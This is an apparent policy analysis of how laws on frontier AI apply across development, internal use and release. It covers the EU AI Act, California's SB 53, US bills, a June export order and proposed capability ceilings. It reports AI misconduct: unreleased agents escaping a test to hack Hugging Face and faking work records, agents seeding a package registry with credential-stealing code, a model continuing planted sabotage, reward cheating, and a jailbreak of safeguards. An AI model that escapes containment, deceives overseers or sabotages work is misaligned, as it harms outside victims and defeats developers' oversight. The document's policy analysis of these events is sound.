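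Anthropic called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, and also the one with the greatest risk from misalignment. It compared the model to an expert mountain guide, who is more careful than a novice but takes clients to more dangerous places. Suppose a new model breaks its rules half as often as the old one, but people trust it with work in which each violation does ten times the damage. The expected harm is then five times as high (0.5 × 10). Capability raises the risk partly by changing the context, because people give a more capable model more important work.

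Verma and Tkeshelashvili dislike the comparison with a guide because a climber can choose to stay home. They think people will be more like passengers on an aircraft, with AI as the engine. People who never use a model may still depend on a bank or hospital that uses one.

Although Verma and Tkeshelashvili are alarmed about misalignment, their remedies mostly address the context of deployment. Anthropic had introduced a 24-hour review before allowing wider use of the model inside the company, but the most worrying behaviour appeared only afterwards, when staff were using it under monitoring. They conclude that tests before release remain necessary but can't be the main form of control. They want developers to release models in stages, watch them in operation, respond to incidents and renew their authorisation repeatedly.

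Misuse and misalignment can occur together. In AISI's sabotage test, Mythos Preview sometimes continued harmful work that was already under way. An attacker could exploit this by planting half-finished sabotage in the files that a company's agent reads. The attacker would intend the harm and could face legal punishment if caught. But the agent would choose how to continue the sabotage and might conceal it from the company, so a rule aimed only at the attacker would address only part of the danger.

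## When do laws on frontier AI begin to apply?

Legislators can make a law on frontier AI apply from development, when a company trains and tests a model, from internal use, when its staff put the model to work, from release, or only once harm has occurred. A law against misuse can wait until somebody misuses a model, but a law meant to prevent harm by an unreleased model has to apply before release. The choice of starting point implies a view about whether the danger lies in a model's general capability or in the context of its deployment.

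The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both use a model's release as the main trigger for their requirements. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was an early test of both laws, because an unreleased OpenAI model did most of the damage. Lawyers disagree about whether either law required OpenAI to report the break-in.

### The EU AI Act

The AI Act started out as a law about use. It still sorts most systems that way, with a few banned uses, strict duties for high-risk ones such as screening job applicants, and few duties for the rest. ChatGPT, which has no single purpose, fitted this scheme badly. After its launch in late 2022, legislators added a section on general-purpose models, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*. (LawAI is a legal research institute.)

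The strictest duties in that section apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must also have a significant impact on the EU market, because the models reach many people or could foreseeably harm health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

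This is close to the capability view, since a model can qualify regardless of its intended use. But reach depends on context, and a model that is never released has no customers. The definition of high-impact capabilities is also relative to the most advanced models, so a skill that met it in 2025 may be too common to meet it by 2027, even if it is just as dangerous.

Article 55(1)(c) requires the developers of these models to report "relevant information about serious incidents" to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. Act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that they must report "without undue delay" and include possible corrective measures. However, Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market or enters service.

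In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, an August 2026 analysis for the Centre for European Policy, a think tank, Küsters argues that the July break-in probably fell outside the reporting rules. The main model was unreleased and the test was internal, and he reads Article 55 as applying only to developers whose models are on the market. He calls the gap structural because developers run their most demanding capability tests before release. He thinks aviation handles this better, because independent accident investigators cover test flights as well as ordinary ones.

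LawAI thinks OpenAI probably did have a duty to report, but its argument needs several steps. Under the Act, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four outcomes:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

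The break-in could plausibly count only as harm to property, but "property" here seems to mean physical objects. OpenAI's agents copied data and ran commands on other people's servers, but they didn't physically damage anything.

The Commission's guidelines offer a way around this problem because they also count serious cybersecurity breaches. One of their examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment. LawAI infers that a model can be the attacker in such a breach as well as the target. The guidelines don't bind courts or companies, but the Commission is the only enforcer of these rules and says it will follow the guidelines. OpenAI has also signed the voluntary Code of Practice, which provides for a report if a model's involvement led, even indirectly, to a serious breach.

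The remaining question is whether the model was on the market. The internal model was not, but OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack, on 9 July, two days before the agents reached Hugging Face. LawAI argues that once Sol brought the incident under the Act, OpenAI had to include the internal model in its report, because a report without the main model in the attack would hardly contain the relevant information. On this reading, OpenAI's duty to report may have depended on the roughly 5% of agents that ran on Sol.

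LawAI's account fits this incident better, because Küsters discusses only the unreleased model. But his conclusion may be right about the next incident, since LawAI accepts that one involving only internal models might go unreported, at least on some readings of the Act.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, which Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper of MIT wrote six months before the break-in, reads Article 2(8) more narrowly than Küsters does. Kwon and Casper point out that a company can put an AI system into service under the Act by supplying it for its own use. Testing before that point may be exempt, but everyday use by the company's staff in the EU would not be. On this reading, the Act would cover a model that writes its developer's code, for example. The reading does less to bring the July break-in under the Act, because the break-in happened during a test.

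OpenAI told the AI Office about the break-in, so no court had to settle the matter. It did not report the May incident in which its agents flooded a public registry of software written in Ruby with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about the law is part of the reason. It suggests protecting companies from sanctions when they report incidents, as aviation does.

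### California's SB 53

SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers to publish a transparency report before they deploy a new frontier model. It defines deployment as making a model available to someone outside the company. Its strictest rules apply only to developers with revenue of at least $500 million, according to the Center for Data Innovation.

Unlike many AI laws, SB 53 also covers developers' internal use of their own models. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess catastrophic risks from this use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must review their assessments before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally". Every quarter, they send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use.

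California therefore treats an unreleased model as a possible danger to the public. But Kwon and Casper note that the law doesn't define "extensively". A developer could take the word to mean how many employees use the model, how long they use it or how much the company relies on the results. LawAI adds that the quarterly summaries cover only the assessments a developer chooses to make, so a developer that makes fewer assessments has less to report.

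Developers must also tell the state about any "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds.

| Kind of incident | Did the July break-in qualify? |
|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that causes death or injury | No |
| Catastrophic harm, such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No |
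| Loss of control of a model that causes death or injury | No, because nobody was hurt |
| A model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Developers don't have to report deception during a test designed to elicit it. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded in July that this exception covered OpenAI's test and the company had no duty to report. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, are more cautious. Their reading fits the exception's wording better, because OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking skill, not deception, and as far as anyone knows did not plan for an attack on a real company.

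Arnold and Llerena also doubted in July that the agents had deceived OpenAI, because no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide what they were doing. There is less reason for that doubt now that LawAI reports that some agents successfully faked records of their work. The last condition is still the hardest to meet, because an attack that injured nobody and cost little falls far short of mass casualties. However, OpenAI's description of the attack as a "warning shot" would help anyone arguing that it revealed a higher risk.

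This condition also works against the purpose of reporting. Arnold and Llerena argue that officials need reports to find out whether an incident reveals a serious danger, but under SB 53 the developer has to know the answer before it reports anything. Even if an incident had been reportable, the report would have contained little information. LawAI notes that the developer has to give only the date of the incident, a brief description, the reason the law covers it, and whether the company was using the model internally. New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same way, so their laws have the same problems.

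State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but that more work remained. A later executive order directed California officials to recommend amendments, including a definition of critical safety incidents that covers cases like this one. LawAI proposes that developers report certain events whether or not harm follows. These include unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, and a cyberattack that a model carries out by itself. Such events are easier to identify than an increase in catastrophic risk because developers can observe them.

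LawAI also wants the duty to cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training. SB 53 covers only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the internal model exceeded that amount.

### Prosecuting OpenAI for the break-in

Perault wants prosecutors to enforce existing laws against people who do harm with AI. The United States already has a law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told KQED that the same intrusion by a foreign state would probably have broken that law and led to an indictment or sanctions.

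A prosecution would be difficult because nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LawAI thinks that prosecutors have an arguable case but that courts would have to resolve hard questions about intent and a company's responsibility for its agents. It recommends that prosecutors test the argument and that Congress extend the law to developers and deployers who recklessly cause break-ins through AI agents.

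A law that applies only after an AI model carries out a break-in would cover models being tested as well as those released as products, because the victim's losses don't depend on whether the model was on sale. Lawmakers who prefer to act only after harm occurs therefore don't need to exempt development. However, such a law can't help officials identify a dangerous model before it hurts anyone.

### Three gaps in the rules on internal use

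Kwon and Casper compared the EU's rules with SB 53, New York's similar law and a federal bill from September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found three gaps that could leave internal models without the oversight legislators intended.

One is unclear scope, as in the dispute over Article 2(8) and the undefined word "extensively". The federal bill has a plainer version of the same problem. It would require developers to give the government materials such as code and model weights on request, and ban them from deploying a model if they did not comply. But it defines deployment as releasing a model from the developer's custody, so the ban could not affect a model the developer kept in-house.

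Another gap is that the laws assume products come in distinct versions, but a company can change an internal model every day. It might train the model further on its own code, give it new tools or connect it to other models. Developers largely decide for themselves which changes are important enough to disclose. Suppose a developer counts only improvements of at least 10% as important, and its model gets 3% better each week. No single week's change would count, but by the next quarterly report, 13 weeks later, the model would be about 47% better (1.03¹³ ≈ 1.47).

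The third gap is that officials lack information about internal models. After a release, they can learn from customers' complaints, researchers' tests and journalists' questions, but none of these exist for a model that only employees use. Officials may have the power to demand documents, but they can't ask about a model they don't know exists. New York makes large developers register with the state, so officials know who the developers are but not which models they have. Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers write a detailed report on a model when they put it on the market. For a purely internal model, officials mostly see a general description of the company's safety procedures.

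Kwon and Casper point out that US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and that drug companies submit their plans to the Food and Drug Administration before testing a new drug on people. AI regulators depend much more on what companies choose to reveal. In July, KQED found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain a model. Other developers may have had no such failures or may not have disclosed them.

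### Rules for companies instead of models or uses

A law can avoid some of these difficulties by applying to a company rather than to a model or a use. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) recommend this approach for frontier AI in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They argue that rules triggered by models and rules triggered by uses both miss important risks.

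Rules about models don't address a spy who steals a valuable training method, or an employee who sabotages a company's safety systems. They can also fail to cover dangers that arise when models work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a highly capable agent that has no dangerous secret information about biology, and the other is much weaker but has some. An official who tested each model separately might pass both, even though they could be dangerous together. A year after they wrote this, OpenAI's agents showed how much models can gain by sharing what they find.

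Rules about use have a different weakness. If a model learns during training to deceive people, the businesses that later use it can rarely detect the problem, can't repair it, and may even be its victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan say it makes little sense to respond to an AI that defrauds its users with regulation of those users. Legislators would also have to predict how people will use models that don't exist yet.

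Perault argued that rules on development would burden startups. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that rules on use can be more burdensome, because they apply to far more people. Their example is HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI involved in important decisions, such as hiring. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that an employer who advertised a job on social media might have had to write an assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. HB 1709 was unusually sweeping, and Perault wants to enforce existing laws, which would be a lighter form of regulating use. But the example shows that regulating use is not always less burdensome than regulating development.

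Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that laws on frontier AI cover any developer that spent more than an illustrative $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. They expect the list of leading companies to change more slowly than the models do, so officials would rarely need to update the rule. A spending test also doesn't discourage developers from testing for dangerous capabilities. If a law applied only to models proven to have such capabilities, a developer could avoid it by not testing for them.

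US regulators approve each drug separately, because a pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later. Many banking rules, by contrast, apply to the whole institution, since a failure in its procedures can quickly make a safe financial product risky. Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank, because it keeps changing its models and can become more dangerous by weakening its security, even if the models stay the same.

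Under such a rule, it would matter much less whether OpenAI's test counted as research, internal use or deployment, because OpenAI would have had duties before it trained the model and would have kept them whether or not it released anything. The paper doesn't specify what the duties should be, so the rule could be anything from a light reporting requirement to strict control.

Spending is still an imperfect guide to danger. A company that found a cheap way to train a powerful model could stay below the $1 billion limit, and so could one that downloaded another developer's model and removed its safeguards. Lowering the limit would catch more of these companies but also many harmless ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't claim that their approach should replace all other rules, and it would be unwise to rely on it alone.

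A 2026 article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum mixes the categories in another way. It argues for regulating use but adds a separate tier for dangerous dual-use functions, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Officials can usually identify a use by asking who is using a model and why, but to decide whether a function belongs in the dangerous tier, they have to ask what it could do if misused, which is a question about capability. A scheme based on use may therefore still need some capability tests for its most dangerous cases.

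### Federal policy in December 2026

In early December 2026, the United States had no federal law of this kind, but it had a voluntary agreement with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The companies signed the White House accord in September, and on 3 December the White House published dates for carrying it out. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists those dates. By 31 December, each company should form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for those controls and aim to have completed a review of its compliance by an independent committee of its board.

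The controls are meant to stop models from reaching "digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. That describes what happened in July, and it can happen in a test as easily as in a product, so in this respect the accord applies earlier than much of the AI Act or SB 53. But a company can break its promises without legal penalty, and Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

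Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed binding rules in the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI publicly admitted its part in the break-in. As introduced, the bill would have given larger developers more duties, including independent audits, incident reports and continuing risk assessments, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Only one of its four triggers for an incident report required harm, while three of the four in SB 53 do. In a press release from the Office of Rep. Trahan, a supporter of the bill said that incidents like that week's escape should not "stay behind closed doors".

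Representative Lori Trahan, one of the original cosponsors, has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) compares her version with two other proposals. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, although the July bill was partly meant to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

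| Measure | Status | Where it would mainly act |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Voluntary | Development and internal use |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill, revised since July | Development and release |
| MONITOR Act | Proposal | Release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Development, internal use, release and harm to others |

The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a developer to get approval before releasing an advanced model. A similar requirement alone would not have stopped the July break-in, because OpenAI never intended to release the internal model and so would have had no reason to apply for approval.

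In September, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) had praised a different idea, putting independent monitors inside AI companies. The SAFE AI Act would do something similar with government evaluators, who could watch a test as it ran. This would help with the lack of information that Kwon and Casper describe, provided the evaluators had the skill and access to understand what they saw.

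The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions by their models that harm outsiders, so a victim like Hugging Face would not have to prove that anyone meant to attack it. It would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, the clearest case among these proposals of treating capability itself as the hazard. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, as long as the time between METR's warning about unreleased models in January 2025 and the break-in at Hugging Face.

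## Should capability itself be restricted?

For 18 days in June 2026, the US government restricted access to two of Anthropic's AI products. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a few organisations that used it to defend computer systems. Both products run on the same model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either one.

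### The June export order

The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on a Friday. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the order covered foreign nationals in the United States and abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) says the company had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

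Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might get hold of Anthropic's models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). Anthropic understood from officials that the immediate cause was a jailbreak. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5, despite its safeguards, to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one.

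Anthropic complied but objected. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and they found the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic also argued that no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent process set out in law.

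Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Lutnick let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies on 26 June. Fable 5 stayed offline, although it had the stronger safeguards. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier with the government's help. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. The company also promised to give officials early access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research.

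### Capability, safeguards or users?

Officials may have thought the danger came from what the model could do, from the failure of its safeguards or from the people using it. Each explanation fits some of the facts.

Capability explains which models officials chose to restrict. The order covered Mythos 5 but not Anthropic's weaker models, although the jailbreak concerned only Fable 5. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners after the government asked it to limit the release (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Nobody had reported a jailbreak of GPT-5.6, so officials seem to have worried about any model above a certain level of capability. But capability can't explain why the controls ended, because Fable 5 still ran on the same model afterwards.

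The failed safeguard better explains the timing. Officials acted after they learned of the jailbreak and relented after Anthropic blocked it. But they took no action against the weaker models that could do the same things without a jailbreak. They presumably feared that a broader jailbreak of Fable 5 would unlock abilities those models lacked.

The order's wording suggests it was aimed at particular users, since it required a licence only for foreigners. By 26 June, however, access depended more on a person's employer than on their nationality. A Canadian could use Mythos 5 only if they worked for one of the approved companies.

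The most plausible reading is that officials thought the combination of a strong model, weak protection and a hostile user was dangerous. They chose the models by capability, but everything they required of Anthropic concerned context, and nobody had to delete the model or make it less capable.

The episode is a poor guide to what the government would do next time, because officials didn't say how much capability was too much. Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress asked Lutnick whether the capability was unique to these models and whether the department had tested others against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). The order also followed a political quarrel, in which President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to allow certain military uses. Kahn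 (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. The request to OpenAI suggests that punishment wasn't the whole explanation.

Export law is also poorly suited to hosted AI. When someone in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on the host's computers and the user receives only the answers. The Commerce Department had advised companies since 2009 that such remote access to software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, Reddie (2026) asks whether laws built to control things can govern capabilities. He thinks the most important risks come from use rather than possession,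 and that regulators are increasingly asking who should have access to a model instead of whether it should exist.

### A ceiling on capability

Five months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026. A company would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, the limits could loosen as confidence in safety, security and alignment methods grew, and as people became more capable.

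Altman and Brockman argue that humans might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were far beyond their understanding. This is an unusually pure form of the capability view, because the danger they describe requires neither a criminal nor a model with bad goals. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future.

The proposal would restrict a company's internal work more than the June order did, because a ceiling applies even to models that only the developer's staff use. Enforcement is its weakest part. Neither this essay nor an earlier one by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, provides for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

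### Perplexity

A ceiling needs a measure. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, suggested perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one token at a time and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If the passage has N tokens and the model gave the correct ones probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln pᵢ)

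Here ln is the natural logarithm, exp reverses it, and Σ adds up the terms for all N tokens. The quantity inside the brackets is called the loss. Lower values of both are better.

Suppose a passage has three tokens, and the model gave the correct ones probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between four equally likely tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

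OpenAI measures loss on internal code that it keeps out of the training data. The loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when OpenAI's models began to solve open problems in mathematics (a fall in perplexity from about 2.7 to 2.1). This small per-token difference compounds, so at the lower loss a model gives a typical passage of 100 tokens a probability about 10 billion times as high (e²³ ≈ 9.7 billion).

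Perplexity avoids some of the problems with testing capability. A hacking score depends on the tools, budget and effort that testers supply, but perplexity requires only the model and some text, so a developer can measure it before building a system around the model. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also points out that loss, from which perplexity is calculated, has remained useful while many benchmarks became obsolete.

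But a model's loss doesn't measure which skills it has. When OpenAI published its figures, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss values. A company that lowers a model's loss from 0.76 to 0.74 can expect a stronger model but can't tell from those numbers whether it can break into a bank.

### Kaplan's objections

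Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's proposal and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but objected to using loss alone as a limit.

Loss covers only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and can add a great deal of skill. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's index of overall capability. These figures appear in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report.

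| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. More broadly, Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so most of the progress came from training after pretraining.

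Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game the limit by changing how they train or test a model so that its loss looks worse while the model stays just as strong. For example, a company could divide text into longer tokens. If a model gives each of two short tokens a probability of 1/2, its perplexity is 2. If the company merges them into one token, the probability is 1/4 and the perplexity is 4, although the model predicts the text equally well. Measuring loss per character would close this loophole. Companies also use different private code for their tests, so outsiders can compare the trends but not the numbers.

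His most serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he warns "may be a more dangerous path". According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic has thousands of sets of practice tasks for this kind of training and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. OpenAI likewise rewarded cheating when it trained the model that attacked Hugging Face. A badly designed limit could therefore make models less skilled at first but more inclined to break rules.

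A limit on perplexity might still slow progress. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that, among models anyone can download, those with the same perplexity still improved 52% as fast as the best ones did overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If leading companies followed the same pattern, a year's progress would take nearly two years under the cap. The delay would probably be shorter, because companies would move staff and computers to kinds of training that the cap didn't cover. Ivanov isn't sure that the pattern applies to those companies at all.

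Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures are closer to what people fear, but they bring back the difficulties of capability tests. A company that wants a low score can try less hard to draw out the model's best performance. Kaplan also raises the possibility of outside evaluators working inside AI companies. They would make this tactic harder to hide, so they may matter more than the choice of measure.

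### Laws that count training operations

Legislators have mostly relied on a cruder measure, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth as many.

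In early December, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that many used far fewer. Some of the most capable models may therefore fall outside California's definition, but outsiders can't tell which ones because Anthropic didn't give a figure for each model. The EU's lower threshold should cover more of them, and the European Commission can also designate a model below it.

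A fixed threshold weakens as training methods improve. If methods became three times as efficient every year, a model that needed 10²⁶ operations today would need about 10²⁵ in two years. Officials could keep lowering the threshold, but it would cover more and more harmless models from small developers.

Frazier and Reddie criticised laws based on compute but were willing to keep thresholds as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Anthropic's disclosure casts doubt even on that use, because a threshold is of little help if the most capable models fall below it. The disclosure doesn't weaken the capability view itself, since these models are just as skilled however cheaply Anthropic trained them. A spending test like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed would probably still cover Anthropic, which spends heavily on research even when a single training run is cheap.

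### The case for resilience

Cheaper training makes it harder to keep a capability from other people. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan discuss this problem in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute and argue against relying on non-proliferation (preventing harm by restricting who can obtain a capability). They would put most of the effort into resilience, which means making society better able to withstand harm and recover from it.

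They argue that non-proliferation has had some success with nuclear weapons because a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck. Developers around the world know the main techniques, and a hostile state can match the best models within months. To keep a capability scarce for longer, a government would have to restrict downloadable models, then remote access to other models, and perhaps what researchers may publish. A discovery that made training much cheaper could still make these restrictions ineffective, and a society that had neglected its other defences would then suffer more.

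Restrictions also burden people who have done nothing wrong. Kapoor and Narayanan call a government measure "extraordinary" to the extent that it acts before harm occurs, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal rulemaking. The June order, issued after they wrote, did all three. Officials acted on a possible attack, the burden fell on Anthropic and its customers, and Lutnick imposed the controls by letter.

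Their main historical example is the fuzzer, a tool that automatically finds flaws in software. Fuzzers have long searched on a scale no human could match, and criminals could download them too. But defenders gained more because they had better access to the programs being tested, and fuzzers became a standard part of computer security. In the 1990s, by contrast, the US government tried to restrict strong encryption because it might help criminals. Courts and later officials undid most of those restrictions, and encryption went on to protect online shopping and banking.

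Kapoor and Narayanan admit that such changes can be painful. In the early years of the internet, teenagers brought down major shopping sites and search engines, and government action might have reduced the damage. They expect hospitals, schools, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk from AI. They recommend protecting these with AI-assisted security testing and payments to people who report flaws. They also want better checks on orders for synthetic DNA and closer tracking of dangerous materials to guard against biological attacks.

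Mythos can both find a flaw and work out how to exploit it, which weakens the comparison with fuzzers. A fuzzer can find an input that crashes a program, but a skilled attacker usually still has to work out how to turn the crash into an attack. Defenders may not keep the advantage they had with fuzzers when the tool does that work too.

### What a few months are worth

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that a delay can help defenders prepare. They think well-run government tests before release could give them that time. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), which also favours resilience, grants that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

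A delay helps only to the extent that defenders use it to repair flaws. Suppose criminals get a tool like Mythos six months after defenders do. If defenders repair 10% of the remaining serious flaws each month, about 53% will be left when criminals get the tool. If they repair 30% a month, about 12% will be left.

Restriction and resilience therefore support each other, at least for a while. Anthropic tried to combine them in April when it gave Mythos Preview to companies that run critical infrastructure so they could repair their systems first. But finding flaws faster doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them, and the Stimson Center warns that software maintainers already struggle to keep up with reports.

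The June order was worse suited to this purpose. For two weeks it took Mythos 5 away from the defenders who were using it, while criminals could still use the weaker models that had found the same flaws. More than 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the order.

### A danger inside the laboratory

Resilience offers less protection against a misaligned model that acts inside its developer's laboratory. Better defences at Hugging Face might have stopped OpenAI's agents in July, as they might have stopped a human intruder, but they would not have protected OpenAI from a model that sabotaged the company's research or copied its own weights.

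Controls on customers miss this danger too, since most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model with no customers.

The argument that rivals catch up within months is also weaker here. Keeping a capability from criminals has limited value if they will get it in nine months whatever the leading company does. But misalignment is most dangerous in the most capable models, which the leading company usually has. If that company stops at a capability ceiling until it can monitor its models properly, it removes the most immediate danger, even if a rival later reaches the same level.

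If the leading companies stop for a year while rivals nine months behind carry on, those rivals would pass the ceiling three months before the year ends, perhaps with worse safeguards. They might take longer, since some of them learn by training on the leaders' models. A ceiling is therefore much more useful if every capable developer accepts it. That requires a measure they can all check, which perplexity does not yet provide.

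### Where the two sides agree

Kapoor and Narayanan think people who disagree about how dangerous AI is can already agree on transparency, audits and legal protection for safety researchers. This comparison shows a wider overlap, though some entries are inferences from each side's arguments.

| Measure | People who put resilience first | People who would restrict capability |
|---|---|---|
| Faster software repairs and checks on orders for synthetic DNA | Support, as the main defence | Support, but think it insufficient |
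| Transparency, audits and protection for safety researchers | Support | Support |
| Tests before release, with early access for defenders | Support if the tests are quick and voluntary | Support, often with a power to block release |
| Limited permissions and monitoring inside AI companies | Support | Support |
| Licences for users of the strongest models | Oppose | Support, mainly against misuse |
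| Restrictions on downloadable models | Oppose | Divided |
| An agreed ceiling on capability | Doubtful | Support, mainly against loss of control |

Tests before release are the closest thing to a compromise, though the two sides want them for different reasons. Kapoor and Narayanan want tests to give defenders advance warning so they can prepare. People who fear the capability itself want a chance to stop the release. The bills before Congress would give a regulator the power to do that.

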